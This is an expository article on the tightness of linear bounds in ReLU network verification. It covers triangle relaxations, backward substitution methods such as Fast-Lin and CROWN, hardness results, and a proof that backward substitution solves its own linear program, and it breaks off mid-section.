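# Tightness of recursive linear bounds in neural network verification

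## The verification problem and two meanings of a tight bound

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some region. Most of the work concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. One popular family of methods computes a lower bound on the network's output over the region. If the bound is high enough, the property holds. Researchers call a bound "tight" or "exact" when nothing can improve it, but this can mean two different things, and a method whose bounds are tight in one sense can still fail to prove true properties.

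In an early test case, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied 45 small networks from a prototype collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes inputs such as the distance to an intruding aircraft and the speeds of both aircraft. One property requires that the score for the advisory "clear of conflict" never exceed 1,500 when the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, and the network's own aircraft is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more. Because the inputs are real numbers, no finite number of tests can establish this property.

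### Verification as a minimisation

A ReLU network alternates two operations. It multiplies its current vector of numbers by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of constants (the biases), then applies the ReLU to each entry of the result. The last layer usually omits the ReLU. Write f(x) for the output on input x. A verification problem adds to f a set X of allowed inputs, typically a box or another convex region with flat sides, and a linear specification: a vector c and a constant c₀ for which

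g(x) = c·f(x) + c₀

should be positive at every x in X. The whole question then comes down to one number:

exact optimum = the minimum of g(x) over all x in X.

The property is true if the minimum of g is positive and false if it is negative. For the aircraft, g is 1,500 minus the score. That property requires the score to be at most 1,500, so it is also true if the minimum is exactly zero.

Robustness of an image classifier can be stated in the same form. Take an image that the network labels correctly, and let X contain every image that differs from it by at most some small ε in each pixel. For each rival label, g is the score of the correct label minus the score of the rival. If the minimum of g over X is positive for every rival, the network labels every image in X correctly and is robust at the original image. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) state the problem this way in *A Convex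 Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) point out in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that verification competitions use an equivalent form, which is to decide whether any input in a given convex region has an output in the region where the decision is wrong.

A toy network makes a useful running example. It computes the larger of two numbers on the unit square, where x₁ and x₂ each lie between 0 and 1, with a single ReLU:

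max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

When x₁ is larger, the ReLU outputs x₁ − x₂, and adding x₂ gives x₁. When x₂ is larger, the ReLU outputs zero, so the sum is x₂. In a strictly layered network, x₂ must also pass through its own ReLU in the hidden layer, which leaves it unchanged because x₂ is never negative here. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) attributes the identity to Carlini and colleagues, who used it to extend Reluplex beyond plain ReLUs.

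The true output ranges from 0, reached only at the corner (0, 0), to 1, reached wherever either input equals 1. Suppose the specification requires the output to stay below 1.2. Then g(x) = 1.2 − max(x₁, x₂), whose exact minimum is 0.2, so the property holds. Checking this by hand takes two cases. The network equals x₁ where x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₂ elsewhere, so each case requires minimizing a linear function over a triangle. Each additional ReLU can double the number of cases.

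### Sound, complete and incomplete

A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a false property true. Even a program that always answers "don't know" is sound. A *complete* verifier is sound and, given enough time, settles every instance. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) describes this as a requirement to either produce an input that violates the specification or prove that no such input exists. An *incomplete* verifier is sound but may stop without an answer.

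Reluplex, by Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs (problems with a linear objective and linear constraints). It adds a rule that splits on a ReLU, treating it as active in one branch and inactive in the other. Reluplex is complete because splitting on every ReLU leaves an ordinary linear problem in each branch, which simplex can settle. In the worst case, n ReLUs produce 2ⁿ branches. For one of the aircraft networks that is 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, though in practice Reluplex could ignore many of the ReLUs. Later complete verifiers use branch and bound, which splits only the cases that a quickly computed bound has failed to decide.

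Some authors apply "complete" to the bound instead of the verdict. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) defines a complete method as one that gives exact bounds in all cases. This is a stronger requirement, because a verdict depends only on the sign of the exact optimum. The two notions are still close, because a verifier that is complete in the verdict sense can be used to approximate the exact optimum to any desired precision by bisection on the constant c₀.

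### Four numbers in order

Incomplete verifiers avoid the case split by solving an easier problem. The original problem is hard because each hidden neuron adds an equation y = ReLU(z), whose graph has a kink. A *convex relaxation* replaces each equation with inequalities that allow every point on the graph and some points off it, as in the triangle described in the next section. The minimum of g under these weaker constraints is the *relaxed optimum*. If the inequalities and the constraints on the input are all linear, finding it means solving a linear program.

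Backward substitution takes even less computation. It picks one line below each ReLU and one above it, and substitutes these lines layer by layer from the output to the input. This leaves a single linear function of x that lies below g throughout X. Its minimum over the box X is the *backward bound*, which takes almost no work to compute.

An attack approaches from the other side. It searches X for an input that makes g small, usually by following the gradient downhill. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that Salman and colleagues use, is of this kind. The four numbers always fall in the same order:

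**backward bound ≤ relaxed optimum ≤ exact optimum ≤ value found by an attack**

The right-hand inequality holds because an attack evaluates g at an actual input, where g cannot be lower than its minimum. In the running example, an attack that tries (0.9, 0.3) finds g = 0.3, while the true minimum is 0.2. The middle inequality holds because relaxing the constraints only adds candidates, which cannot raise the minimum. The left-hand inequality requires that the chosen lines bound every point the relaxation permits and that both calculations assume the same limits on the value entering each neuron. Then the linear function lies below g on the entire relaxed region, so its minimum cannot exceed the relaxed optimum.

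A positive backward bound proves the property, and a negative attack value refutes it. In between, the verifier has no answer.

Suppose the four numbers for a property are −0.4, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 (invented figures). The property is true. A better choice of lines might raise the backward bound from −0.4 to −0.1, the relaxed optimum, which no choice of lines for that relaxation can exceed. The bound would then be exact in the sense that it solves the relaxed problem, but it would still be negative, so the property would remain unproved. If the relaxed optimum were 0.1 instead, raising the bound to it would prove the property.

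"The bound is exact" can refer to either of the two middle numbers, and papers use it both ways. Salman and colleagues use "exact verifiers" to mean those that find the exact optimum, but in the same abstract they refer to the "exact solution" to a relaxed problem. Their "optimal" relaxation is the best convex treatment of each nonlinear layer taken separately, not of the network as a whole. A claim of tightness is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which problem's optimum the bound attains.

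The distinction disappears when the limits on each ReLU's input show that it stays on one side of zero throughout X. The network is then linear on X, the relaxation is exact, and the first three numbers coincide. According to Katz and colleagues, some earlier verification work was restricted to input regions small enough for this to happen.

### Why anyone settles for a relaxation

A network without ReLUs, whose units pass their input through unchanged, computes a linear function plus a constant. Verifying it is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size), as *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) shows that verification still takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit.

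In general, deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short, quickly checkable evidence, which here is the violating input. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give P = NP, which few complexity theorists expect. Proving that a property holds is the complementary problem, so it is coNP-complete.

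In 2017, Katz and colleagues gave the original proof that verification is NP-complete. They proved hardness by translating 3-SAT into verification. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "A or B or not C". Sälzer and Lange found a flaw in each half of the proof. To prove membership in NP, Katz and colleagues needed to show that a violating input can be written with a reasonable number of digits, and they did not. In the hardness proof, a small subnetwork meant to reject inputs that were not close to 0 or 1 accepted everything in between. Sälzer and Lange repaired both halves, so the theorem stands, and they showed that verification is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

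Their one-layer construction is short enough to give in full. Let each of n variables be an input between 0 and 1, and let the network compute

h(x) = Σᵢ [ReLU(½ − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − ½)] − Σ ReLU(1 − sum of the clause's three literals),

where the second sum runs over the clauses and a negated variable enters as 1 − xᵢ. The first sum rewards inputs for being far from ½, and reaches its maximum of n/2 only when every input is 0 or 1. The second sum charges a penalty of 1 for each clause that such an assignment leaves false. Take three variables and the single clause "A or B or C". At (1, 0, 0) the network outputs 3/2, the maximum. At (0, 0, 0) it outputs 3/2 − 1 = ½, and at the centre of the cube it outputs 0. In general h reaches n/2 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Now set g = n/2 − h. Its exact optimum is zero if the formula is satisfiable and positive if it is not, so a verifier that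 could always tell these apart would solve 3-SAT.

Unless P = NP, therefore, no verifier can be sound, complete and polynomial-time on every network. A verifier could still be complete and fast on most networks people care about, or fast but sometimes inconclusive. The obvious ways of restricting the problem do not help much. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves NP-completeness even for deep networks with four neurons per layer and a single input between 0 and 1. The hard cases also do not depend on delicately balanced weights. Soltanalian adds random noise to every weight and bias and shows, under a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, that no complete verifier has polynomial expected running time for every starting network. Both results concern worst-case networks, though, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are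 hard to verify.

Even approximating the answer can be hard. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) considered the radius, which is the size of the smallest change to an input that flips the network's decision, measured by adding up the absolute changes to all coordinates (the ℓ₁ norm). They proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a radius within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n of the true one, where n is the number of neurons and o(1) is a term that vanishes as n grows. For n = 10,000, ln n is about 9.

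The proof starts from set cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible from a list so that together they contain every element. In the simplest version, each set becomes an input that is 0 or 1, and each element becomes a hidden neuron. All inputs start at 0. Switching an input to 1 selects its set and adds 1 to the size of the perturbation, and the output turns positive only when the selected sets cover every element. The smallest perturbation that makes the output positive therefore equals the number of sets in the smallest cover, and this number is known to be hard to approximate within that factor. For real-valued inputs, Weng and colleagues add a component that stops an attacker from gaining much by selecting a fraction of a set.

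That result limits certified radii, not bounds on g over a fixed region. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that approximating a ReLU network's maximum output within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. The same is true of the minimum, since negating the output turns one problem into the other. Multiplicative approximation is hard because, when the maximum is known to be nonnegative, an estimate within any factor of it is positive exactly when the maximum is, so the estimate also settles whether the maximum is positive. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues show that approximating the minimum output to within a certain additive constant is also NP-hard. Unless P = NP, then, no polynomial-time method can guarantee bounds this close to the exact optimum for every network, though it may do well on particular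 ones.

A relaxation built from a polynomial number of linear inequalities can be solved in polynomial time. If such a relaxation could be built in polynomial time for every network, and its optimum always equalled the exact one, P would equal NP. Assuming P ≠ NP, the middle inequality must therefore be strict for some networks, although the hardness theorems do not establish on which trained networks it is strict, or by how much. Complexity theory does not rule out equality in the left-hand inequality, because the backward bound and the relaxed optimum can both be computed in polynomial time.

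## 2018: Bounding a network by backward substitution

The relaxed optimum and the backward bound start from the same description of a single ReLU. Suppose a verifier knows that the value z entering a ReLU always lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, called the neuron's *intermediate bounds*. Only *unstable* neurons, those with l < 0 < u, need relaxation.

### The triangle over one ReLU

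For an unstable neuron, the graph of y = max(0, z) has two pieces: a flat segment from (l, 0) to the origin and a rising one from the origin to (u, u). The smallest convex region containing both is the triangle with those three points as corners. Its sides give three inequalities:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The first two extend the linear pieces of the ReLU. The third is the chord joining the two ends of the graph, and the ReLU never rises above it because it is convex. The triangle has area u|l|/2. It is tallest at z = 0, where the true output is 0 but the relaxation allows any value up to u|l|/(u − l).

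*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) used this triangle relaxation inside a complete solver. The solver fixes some ReLUs as active or inactive and discards that combination if the relaxed linear program has no solution. It computes its first intermediate bounds with interval arithmetic, which adds up the smallest contribution each incoming value could make to get the lower bound, and the largest to get the upper bound. The solver can then minimise and maximise each neuron's value over the linear program, redraw the triangles with the narrower bounds, and repeat.

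That takes two linear programs per neuron per round. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, dropped the search and used the relaxation alone to certify robustness. But they considered solving even one linear program for each pair of image and rival label too slow with standard solvers.

### One line below, one line above

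Backward substitution avoids the solver by keeping just one *bounding line* on each side of the ReLU. Above, it keeps the chord. Below, it needs a replacement for two lines that meet at a corner, and any line

y ≥ αz, with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1,

will do. To see that it is valid, multiply y ≥ z by α, multiply y ≥ 0 by 1 − α, and add.

No single α follows the ReLU on both sides of zero. With α = 0 the line is exact for negative z and too low by z for positive z. With α = 1 it is exact for positive z and too low by |z| for negative z. The area between the line and the ReLU is

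½[αl² + (1 − α)u²],

which is linear in α and so is smallest at one of the two ends. If u ≥ |l|, the best choice by this measure is α = 1, and otherwise it is α = 0. The area left over is then the smaller of l²/2 and u²/2. A line parallel to the chord, with α = u/(u − l), leaves an area of u|l|/2, which is never smaller. For l = −1 and u = 3, the areas are 0.5 and 1.5.

However, the slope with the smallest area may not give the tightest final bound, so later methods tune α.

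### The recursion

Let layer k compute zₖ = Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ followed by hₖ = ReLU(zₖ), starting from h₀ = x, and let the output be f(x) = zₘ. The algorithm carries a row of coefficients a and a constant d, and maintains the inequality

g(x) ≥ a·hₖ + d for every x in X.

This holds with equality at the last hidden layer, k = m − 1, if a = cWₘ and d = c·bₘ + c₀. The algorithm then alternates between two steps.

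1. *Through the ReLUs.* Where the coefficient aᵢ is positive or zero, replace the neuron's output by its lower line, so that aᵢ becomes αᵢaᵢ. Where aᵢ is negative, use the upper line instead, because multiplying by a negative number turns an upper bound into a lower one. With sᵢ = uᵢ/(uᵢ − lᵢ), the coefficient becomes sᵢaᵢ and the constant d changes by −aᵢsᵢlᵢ, which is negative. A stable neuron has slope 1 or 0 and adds nothing to d.
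2. *Through the weights.* Substitute zₖ = Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ. The constant d grows by a·bₖ, and a becomes aWₖ.

After the first layer, hₖ₋₁ is the input itself, and the result is a single linear function with g(x) ≥ a·x + d throughout X. If X is the ball of radius ε around x₀ in some norm, the minimum of that function is

a·x₀ + d − ε‖a‖∗,

where ‖a‖∗ is the *dual norm*, defined as the largest value of a·v over all v of norm at most 1. For an ℓₚ ball, the dual norm is the one whose exponent q satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1. If each pixel may move by up to ε, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute coefficients, since the worst input moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction. An upper bound on g comes from the same procedure with the two lines swapped.

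In *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) state this recursion as a theorem for any activation function that lies between two lines. They also recommend putting the difference between two labels' scores into the last layer before starting, because bounding the scores separately and then subtracting would let each score take its worst value at a different input.

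### The larger of two numbers

In the running example, the network computes x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) on the unit square. The ReLU's input z lies between −1 and 1, so the chord is ½(z + 1).

For a lower bound on the output, the ReLU has coefficient +1 and takes its lower line, which gives

x₂ + α(x₁ − x₂) = αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂.

Neither coefficient is negative, so for every permitted α the bound's minimum over the square is 0, which is also the true minimum.

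For an upper bound, the ReLU takes the chord:

x₂ + ½(x₁ − x₂ + 1) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½.

This upper bound reaches 1.5 at the corner (1, 1), although the network never outputs more than 1. At that corner the ReLU receives 0 and outputs 0, but the chord's value is ½. Changing the lower line would not tighten the bound, because the calculation does not use it. The linear program gives no tighter bound here, because a ReLU output of ½ at (1, 1) satisfies all three of the triangle's constraints.

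The earlier specification, that the output stay below 1.2, needs the upper bound. In the layered form of the network, x₂ passes through a second, stable ReLU. The recursion starts from a = (−1, −1) and d = 1.2. It replaces the first ReLU with its chord, because the first coefficient is negative, and the second with its exact slope of 1, because that ReLU is stable. This gives a = (−½, −1) and d = 0.7. Multiplying by the first layer's weights then gives a = (−½, −½). The square is a ball of radius ½ around (½, ½), so the backward bound is 0.7 − ½ − ½ × 1 = −0.3. The exact optimum is 0.2, so the property is true, but the verifier cannot prove it because the backward bound is negative.

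### Where the intermediate bounds come from

To draw the bounding lines for an unstable neuron, the recursion needs that neuron's l and u, which it can compute itself. The values entering the first hidden layer are linear in x, so their limits are exact. Using those limits, the algorithm treats each neuron of the second layer as if it were the network's output and runs a backward pass from it, once for each limit. It then does the same for each later layer. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an outer forward pass with an inner backward pass.

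The two recursions require very different amounts of computation. One backward pass for one specification multiplies a row by a matrix at each layer, which takes O(mn²) operations for m layers of n neurons. Bounding a whole layer requires a pass with n rows, which Zhang and colleagues give as O(mn³). Since every earlier layer needs its own pass, the total is O(m²n³). In a network with seven layers of 1,000 neurons and 1,000 inputs, the final pass takes about 7 million multiplications, while the intermediate bounds take about 15 billion for the lower bounds and another 15 billion for the upper bounds.

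Interval arithmetic would supply limits with far less computation, but these can be too loose to be useful. Wong and Kolter tried it on a random network with four hidden layers of 100 neurons, where the first output ranged from 1.81 to 1.85. Interval arithmetic gave a range of −11.68 to 13.47, while the triangle relaxation followed the true range closely. Interval arithmetic treats each neuron's limits as independent, even though all the neurons depend on the same inputs.

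Loose limits also loosen the bounds in later layers. Extend the running example with another ReLU, which receives max(x₁, x₂) − 1.2. This input is always negative, so the new ReLU always outputs 0. But a backward pass gives the input an upper limit of 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3, so the neuron appears unstable. Its chord has slope 0.3/1.5 = 0.2, and the final upper bound on its output is 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3. With interval arithmetic, the input's upper limit would be 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, the slope 0.4, and the final bound 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6. The gap in the first layer therefore makes a stable neuron appear unstable, and using the looser interval limits doubles the resulting error.

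The lines depend on the limits, which depend on ε, so the final bound is not a simple function of ε. Zhang and colleagues therefore use binary search to find the largest radius they can certify, recomputing the lines, limits and final bound at each step.

### Four methods and their lower lines

Four methods from this period share the recursion and differ mainly in the line they draw below an unstable ReLU. Weng and colleagues developed Fast-Lin, and Zhang and colleagues developed CROWN. Singh, Gehr and colleagues presented DeepPoly in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (2019). It came out of abstract interpretation, a branch of program analysis that tracks a simplified description of all the values a variable can take.

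| Method | Slope of the lower line | Slope for l = −1, u = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-Lin | u/(u − l), parallel to the chord | 0.75 |
| Wong and Kolter | any α from 0 to 1, fixed in practice at u/(u − l) | 0.75 |
| CROWN | 1 if u ≥ −l, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| DeepPoly | 0 or 1, whichever gives the smaller area | 1 |

DeepPoly stores two numerical limits and two linear expressions for each neuron. It substitutes the expressions back to the input using the same sign rule, as *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) describes. *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (2020) gives the minimum-area rule for the slope. According to *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020), DeepPoly also inserts the numerical limits at each layer on the way back, which gives a candidate bound each time. All the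 candidates are valid, so the analysis can keep the best one.

When the lines are parallel, the slope is the same whichever one the sign rule picks, so the upper and lower bounds share their coefficients and can be computed in one pass. CROWN doesn't require parallel lines, so it needs two sets of coefficients. On a CIFAR-10 image classifier with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, Zhang and colleagues found that CROWN took about twice as long as Fast-Lin and certified a radius 26% larger. On a four-layer network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the radius was around 20% larger.

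CROWN also handles smooth activations such as tanh. Where the curve bends downward, a chord lies below it and a tangent above it. Where the curve bends upward, their positions are reversed. If the interval includes zero, the method uses binary search to look for a tangent through one end of the curve.

Weng and colleagues measured the loss from these shortcuts on networks small enough for Reluplex to find the true radius. On an MNIST network with two layers and 20 neurons per layer, Fast-Lin certified an average radius of 0.0309 in the per-pixel norm over 100 images. Solving the linear programs exactly at every neuron raised this only to 0.0319, while the true radius was 0.0777. Most of the shortfall therefore came from relaxing the network, and little from replacing the linear program with a backward pass. That replacement made a larger difference in the Euclidean norm, where Fast-Lin certified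 0.628 and the linear programs 0.918.

On a two-layer network with 1,024 neurons per layer, Fast-Lin took 156 milliseconds per image. A linear-programming baseline took 20.8 seconds and gave a per-pixel radius about 10% larger.

The bound's tightness depends as much on the network as on the method. Wong and Kolter trained an MNIST classifier to keep their own bound small. They could then guarantee an error rate of at most 5.82% when every pixel may change by up to 0.1, close to the 4.11% error that a PGD attack caused. For a conventionally trained network, the guaranteed limit was an uninformative 100%, while the attack caused 81.68% error. Training had left few unstable neurons in any layer of the robust network, so few triangles loosened its bound.

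### The same arithmetic from the dual side

Wong and Kolter derived their method from the dual of the linear program rather than by substituting lines. Every linear minimisation problem has a dual, which is a maximisation problem whose value at any point satisfying its constraints is a lower bound on the original minimum. A verifier can therefore skip the optimisation and evaluate the dual at one such point that is easy to compute.

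They showed that such points come from a backward pass through a modified copy of the network. The pass starts from ν = −c and multiplies by the transposed weights at each layer. At an unstable neuron, it multiplies a positive entry by u/(u − l) and a negative entry by α. It leaves the entry unchanged at an active neuron and sets it to zero at an inactive one.

Write ν = −a, and this is backward substitution. A positive entry of ν is a negative coefficient, which takes the slope of the chord. A negative entry of ν is a positive coefficient, which takes the slope of the lower line. The terms of the dual objective match as well:

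- the bias terms −ν·b are the contributions a·b to the constant;
- the input terms are a·x₀ − ε‖a‖₁, the minimum over a ball in the per-pixel norm;
- each unstable neuron with positive ν adds lν, which equals −asl when a is the coefficient before the chord's slope s multiplies it.

In the dual linear program, each side of the triangle has a multiplier, and α is the share of the two lower sides' total multiplier that goes to y ≥ z, with the rest going to y ≥ 0. Weng and colleagues noticed that their procedure for the intermediate bounds matched Wong and Kolter's when both used the slope u/(u − l). Weng and colleagues had chosen that slope for speed, while Wong and Kolter had justified it by a separate argument about the dual. Salman and colleagues later wrote the dual pass for general bounding lines and recovered CROWN from it by changing only α.

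The backward bound cannot exceed the relaxed optimum because it is the value of one dual point, which may not be the best one. For the weaker linear program that contains only the two chosen lines per neuron, the backward pass reaches the optimum under conditions set out in a 2019 proof.

### The gap between parallel lines

When each neuron's two bounding lines are parallel, it is possible to identify exactly where the looseness comes from. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) proves this result for networks whose activations are Bernstein polynomials, a family of smooth curves, but the algebra requires only that the lines be parallel, so it also covers Fast-Lin.

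Let neuron j have lower and upper lines with the same slope, separated by a vertical distance βⱼ. Let Λⱼ be the coefficient on its output when the backward pass arrives there. If L(x) and U(x) are the final linear functions below and above the network's output, then

**U(x) − L(x) = Σⱼ |Λⱼ| βⱼ,**

where the sum runs over all neurons.

With equal slopes, the sign rule affects only the constants, so both passes carry the same coefficients through every layer. At a neuron with positive Λⱼ, the upper pass adds Λⱼ times the upper offset and the lower pass adds Λⱼ times the lower offset, a difference of Λⱼβⱼ. If Λⱼ is negative, the offsets swap and the difference is |Λⱼ|βⱼ. Summing these differences over the neurons proves the identity. Since x does not appear on the right-hand side, the distance is the same at every input.

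For a ReLU with Fast-Lin's lines, β is u|l|/(u − l), the height of the triangle at zero. In the running example, β is ½ and the coefficient is 1, so the two linear functions, ½x₁ + ½x₂ and ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½, are ½ apart. The numerical bounds, 0 and 1.5, are further apart because each linear function varies by 1 over the square.

CROWN's lines need not be parallel, and the identity fails when they are not. With α = 1, the lower function in the example is x₁, and its distance from the upper function ranges from 0 at (1, 0) to 1 at (0, 1).

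The sum, δ, also limits the error in the backward bound. The minimum of U is δ above the minimum of L, and the exact optimum lies between them. For the specification that the output stay below 1.2, the backward bound is −0.3 and δ is ½, so the exact optimum is at most 0.2, which happens to be its true value. In a deep network, δ may be too large for this limit to be useful.

Albool and Shoukry use each neuron's term |Λⱼ|βⱼ to decide which neuron's interval to split. Halving the interval of a smooth activation cuts its β to about a quarter, so they expect the split to reduce that neuron's term by three quarters. Splitting a ReLU at zero removes its whole term, because the function is linear on each side. A tall triangle is not always the best one to split, since later layers may give that neuron's output almost no weight.

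## 2019: Proof that backward substitution solves its own linear program

At each neuron, backward substitution checks the sign of one coefficient and picks the matching line, without searching for the best choice. Salman and colleagues call this "greedy". In their framework, the recursion gives a lower bound on the relaxed optimum or, in the dual, the value of one feasible point. Neither description rules out that a linear-programming solver could find a better bound from the same lines.

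*Fastened CROWN* (Lyu, Ko and colleagues, 2020), which first appeared online in late 2019, proved that backward substitution solves its own linear program if three conditions hold.

### The theorem

The unknowns of the linear program are the input x and, for each hidden layer k, the values zₖ entering the ReLUs and the values hₖ leaving them. The program minimises g, which is linear in the last layer's outputs, under these constraints:

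- x lies in X, and zₖ = Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ, with h₀ = x;
- each neuron's output lies on or between its two bounding lines;
- each neuron's input lies between its intermediate bounds l and u.

Call this the *two-line program*. The *triangle program* is different, because it keeps both lower sides of the triangle, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z. According to Theorem 1 of Lyu and colleagues, CROWN's backward bound equals the optimum of the two-line program if

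1. the program has exactly one lower and one upper line per neuron;
2. the recursion uses those same lines;
3. the backward passes that produced the intermediate bounds used them too.

The third condition is *self-consistency*. The theorem covers upper bounds as well.

Half of the theorem is the familiar inequality that the backward bound cannot exceed the program's optimum, which holds because no substitution can raise g. The other half requires a feasible point where g equals the bound. There are at least three ways to complete the argument.

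### Building a point that attains the bound

We run the backward pass and record which line it uses at each neuron. The pass ends with a linear function of x. Let x* be an input in X that minimizes this function.

Starting from x*, we compute the first layer's inputs z₁ = W₁x* + b₁ and place each neuron's output on the line that the backward pass used for it. (If the coefficient was zero, either line works.) We then feed these outputs into the next layer and continue to the end of the network. Every inequality in the backward pass now holds with equality, so g at this point equals the backward bound.

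In the running example, the upper bound on max(x₁, x₂) was 1.5. The construction starts from x* = (1, 1), where the ReLU receives 0. The backward pass used the chord, so the ReLU's output is set to the chord's value at 0, which is ½, and the network's output is 1.5.

Zhu, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, give a helpful picture of the same point for Fast-Lin, whose two lines are parallel. Replace each unstable ReLU with multiplication by its slope s = u/(u − l), which makes the whole network linear. Then imagine an adversary at each unstable neuron who may add anything from 0 to β, the vertical distance between the lines. Another adversary perturbs the input. The lowest value they can reach together is

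backward bound = g_lin(x₀) − ε‖a‖∗ − Σⱼ |Λⱼ|βⱼ,

where g_lin(x₀) is the specification's value when the unperturbed input x₀ passes through the linear network, a is the row of coefficients on the input, and the sum runs over the unstable neurons whose output has a negative coefficient Λⱼ.

They illustrate it with a network that computes x₂ − |x₁|, written as

−ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

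Take x₀ = (0.1, 0.42) and let each input move by up to 0.2. Then x₁ ranges from −0.1 to 0.3, so the first two ReLUs are unstable, with slopes ¾ and ¼ and β = 0.075 for both. The linear network gives 0.37 at x₀. Its coefficients on the input are −½ and 1, so changing the input can lower the output by up to 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3. The two neurons can each lower it by another 0.075. The backward bound is therefore 0.37 − 0.3 − 0.15 = −0.08.

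This picture also shows why greedy choices are optimal. Each adversary chooses from its own range without restricting the others, so the worst joint outcome comes from the worst choice at every neuron. This independence depends on the program's third constraint, l ≤ z ≤ u, never excluding a value that the other constraints allow.

### Where self-consistency enters

The constructed point obeys the network's linear equations. It remains to check that every z lies between l and u, and that an output on one line is on the correct side of the other.

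The second requirement follows from the first. Between l and u, the lower line runs below the ReLU and the upper line above it, so they are in the right order. Outside that range, the order can reverse. A lower line of slope 1 meets the chord at z = u and lies above it for larger z. A lower line of slope 0 meets the chord at z = l and lies above it for smaller z. Fast-Lin's lines are parallel and never cross, but z can still fall outside [l, u].

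Because the limits are self-consistent, induction on the layers shows that z stays within them. The first layer's inputs are linear in x and their limits are exact, so z₁ is within bounds. The lower line is therefore not above the upper line at z₁, and an output on either line lies between the two. For a neuron in the second layer, the lower limit l came from a backward pass that relied only on x lying in X and each first-layer output lying between its lines. The constructed point satisfies both conditions, so z₂ cannot be less than l. The same reasoning shows that z₂ cannot exceed u, and the argument repeats for each later layer.

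If the earlier pass had used different lines, the constructed outputs might not lie between those lines, and the limit need not hold at this point. A network with one hidden layer has no earlier pass, so the condition always holds.

Fast-Lin and CROWN both satisfy this condition when they compute their own limits, because each method sets a neuron's slopes from l and u and reuses them in every later pass. Zhu and colleagues rely on this without comment. Their original relaxed problem includes the limits as constraints, but the rewritten problem with the adversaries omits them. Omitting them is harmless because Zhu and colleagues compute each limit by solving the same kind of problem for that neuron.

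The proof requires only that the final linear function attain its minimum on X, so X need not be a box or even convex. The result still holds when X is a Euclidean ball, although the curved constraint means the problem is no longer strictly a linear program.

### Matching it with a dual solution

The inequality half of the proof amounts to a solution of the dual program, with one multiplier for each constraint. At a neuron whose output has coefficient a, the lower line has multiplier a if a is positive, and the upper line has multiplier |a| if a is negative. All other multipliers are zero, including those on l and u. The resulting dual value is the backward bound.

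No dual value exceeds the original minimum, and this dual value equals g at the constructed point, so both solutions are optimal. The multipliers also satisfy complementary slackness, the standard test for an optimal pair, which requires that a multiplier be positive only where the point lies on the corresponding line.

Salman and colleagues had most of these ingredients. They proved that the relaxed problem and its dual have the same optimum, and they wrote down the recursion's multipliers. But equal optima only imply that some dual solution attains the relaxed optimum, not that the recursion's solution does, so their formula for the bound has an inequality sign where Lyu and colleagues have an equality.

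Their duality theorem was also harder to prove because it covers relaxations with curved sides as well as straight ones. The textbook proof, which uses Slater's condition, may not apply because it requires a point that satisfies every inequality strictly. For example, suppose a neuron has weight 0 and bias −1, and the verifier has assigned it limits of −1 and 1. Its input is always −1, where the lower side and the chord meet, so no point lies strictly between them. Salman and colleagues instead showed that loosening the constraints slightly can lower the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the loosening.

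In the dual, a solver has two options that the recursion does not use. It could put extra weight t on both of a neuron's lines at once, but this changes the bound by −t times the distance between the lines, which cannot help while the upper line is at or above the lower one. Likewise, a lemma of Salman and colleagues shows that cancelling the weight common to both lines never lowers the dual value. The solver could also put weight on the limits l or u, but this can help only if the limits exclude something the lines allow, and self-consistent limits never do.

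### Eliminating the variables one at a time

A third proof treats the recursion as a method for removing variables from a system of inequalities. We add a variable t with t ≥ g and look for the smallest t for which the system has a solution.

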